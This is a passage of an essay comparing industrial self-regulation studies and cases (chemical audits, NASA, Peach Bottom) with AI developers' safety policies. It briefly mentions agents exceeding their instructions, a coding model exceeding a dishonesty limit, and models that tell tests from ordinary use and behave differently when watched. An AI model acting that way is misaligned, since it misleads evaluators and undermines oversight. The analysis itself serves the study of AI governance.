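Organisations can respond differently to the uncertainty that weak science leaves. When Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was safely below a threshold, it added safeguards. OpenAI did the same for cyber capability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it left out safeguards against misalignment because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. The immature science left room for judgement in both cases, and convenience may have influenced OpenAI's judgement.

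### What makes self-regulation hold

A handful of well-known cases cannot show which conditions matter most, so larger samples are useful here. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of US industrial facilities that were subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked when a facility that had committed itself to self-regulation went on to improve its compliance. They had three main findings:

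- Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- They were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.
- Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

The finding about competitors bears on the economic argument, because a company that knows the regulator is also watching its rivals has less reason to fear that they will cut corners and undercut it. The finding about threats is more surprising. A company that commits itself under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, and signing is often enough to achieve that. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's own sense of what is right but cannot replace deterrence, rather than that enforcement does harm.

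Regulators do not choose at random whom to watch or threaten, so some of these differences may come from the facilities themselves. The results still fit several of the older cases. Peach Bottom already had a bad record when INPO was pressing it to improve. The investment banks joined the SEC's programme partly to avoid restrictions in Europe. But INPO grew out of a severe accident and strong official criticism, so a commitment made under pressure can still lead to serious inspections.

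Sanctions may also affect who joins. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary, at least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that did not attract dirtier companies had a history of expelling members that did not comply.

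If outsiders treat membership as a sign of good conduct and nobody checks, a company with a bad record has the most to gain by joining. Economists call this danger adverse selection. A second danger, moral hazard, arises after a company has joined, because membership protects its reputation and so lets it take less care. The threat of expulsion could reduce both dangers. But Lenox and Nash offered this only as a possible reason for the pattern, and four programmes are too few to rule out others. The textile programme, for instance, was optional for the association's members. According to Nash, about a third took part, and they tended to supply clothing brands that had their own codes.

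Expulsion is also a limited threat, because a company that dislikes the rules can leave before anyone punishes it. Lenox suggests that large, well-known companies keep such programmes going because they suffer most when the industry's reputation falls. They may put up with members that do nothing, since a weak programme still protects them better than none.

Customers can be stricter. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) studied companies in China certified under international management standards. How fully a company complied depended on its own capabilities, what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it, and what penalties it expected from them. A buyer therefore could not tell from the certificate alone how well a company was following the standard.

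Some chemical manufacturers acted on the same doubt about their distributors. The distributors' compulsory audit checked, for example, whether a company had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. Nash reports that a group of 18 manufacturers paid for a further inspection, which described how workers actually unloaded the chemicals.

Customers of AI developers have less reason to pay for that kind of check. A chemical manufacturer may be blamed when a distributor spills its product, but a business that buys access to a model will seldom suffer if a stranger uses the same model to attack someone else. Business customers do have reason to care about failures that affect them directly, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions on their computers.

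### The cases that nobody hears about

Most of the cases became known through accidents, leaks, lawsuits or complaints. When an organisation quietly follows a burdensome rule, there is no accident to investigate and little for reporters to write about, so compliance is probably more common than a list of famous cases suggests. But the list also omits undiscovered departures, so the true rate of departure could be higher or lower than it appears.

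Someone who studies only famous failures may find weak oversight in all of them and conclude that weak oversight causes failure. To test that, they would also need to know how often people followed the rules under weak oversight. NASA's managers made a related mistake before the Challenger launch, when they compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals. King and Lenox avoided this problem by studying thousands of chemical plants, whether or not anything had gone wrong there. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also avoided it.

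Even routine audits can leave out the worst cases. By April 2000, according to Nash, auditors had made more than 120 visits to chemical distributors and told only three companies that they needed a second visit, a failure rate of at most 2.5%. But the association had already expelled nine companies for refusing the visits, and some of them may have refused because they expected to fail.

Differences in openness also distort comparisons. Suppose two AI companies each break their own rules ten times in a year. One detects and publishes nine of the breaches, while the other publishes one. The first will look nine times worse, although both broke their rules equally often. Some of the evidence against OpenAI and Anthropic comes from their own documents, so in a count of known departures they would look worse than a developer with the same record that published nothing.

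### How AI differs from the older industries

It is unusually hard to measure whether an AI model has crossed a developer's threshold. A chemical plant can weigh what it releases, and Thiokol measured seal erosion to a thousandth of an inch. An AI developer has to estimate whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and it cannot test this by having someone make one. It relies on substitutes such as written questions and limited laboratory trials, which may give ambiguous results.

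Precise measurement would not solve the problem by itself. In 1985, Thiokol measured erosion nearly twice the calculated maximum, and NASA kept flying. Still, a numerical limit makes departures from a rule easier to see. Outsiders could tell that xAI's coding model had exceeded the limit on dishonesty, but the test had little to do with catastrophe. A developer may have to choose between a threshold that outsiders can easily check and one that closely tracks the danger.

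AI companies' rules also change much faster. The chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 but didn't set a deadline for putting it into practice until 1996. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after version 3.0 took effect. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly, whereas one of NASA's tracking systems still listed the booster joint's old rating three years after NASA changed it. But a rule rarely requires a company to give up something it wants, and the company may replace a version before that happens. An observer then has little evidence of whether the company would have followed that version.

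Companies in the older industries also tested themselves. Chemical manufacturers graded their own progress, Thiokol certified its own boosters, and the investment banks used their own models to calculate capital. Outsiders could still measure some of the results, for example by sampling the smoke from a factory's chimney. Outsiders can test an AI model that is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to test one that only its staff use, or a public model with its safeguards switched off.

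Independent testers would also have trouble observing normal behavior. Operators at Peach Bottom could stay awake while an inspector was in the control room, and some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use. The operators knew what they were hiding, but a model may behave differently under test without anyone at the AI company knowing.
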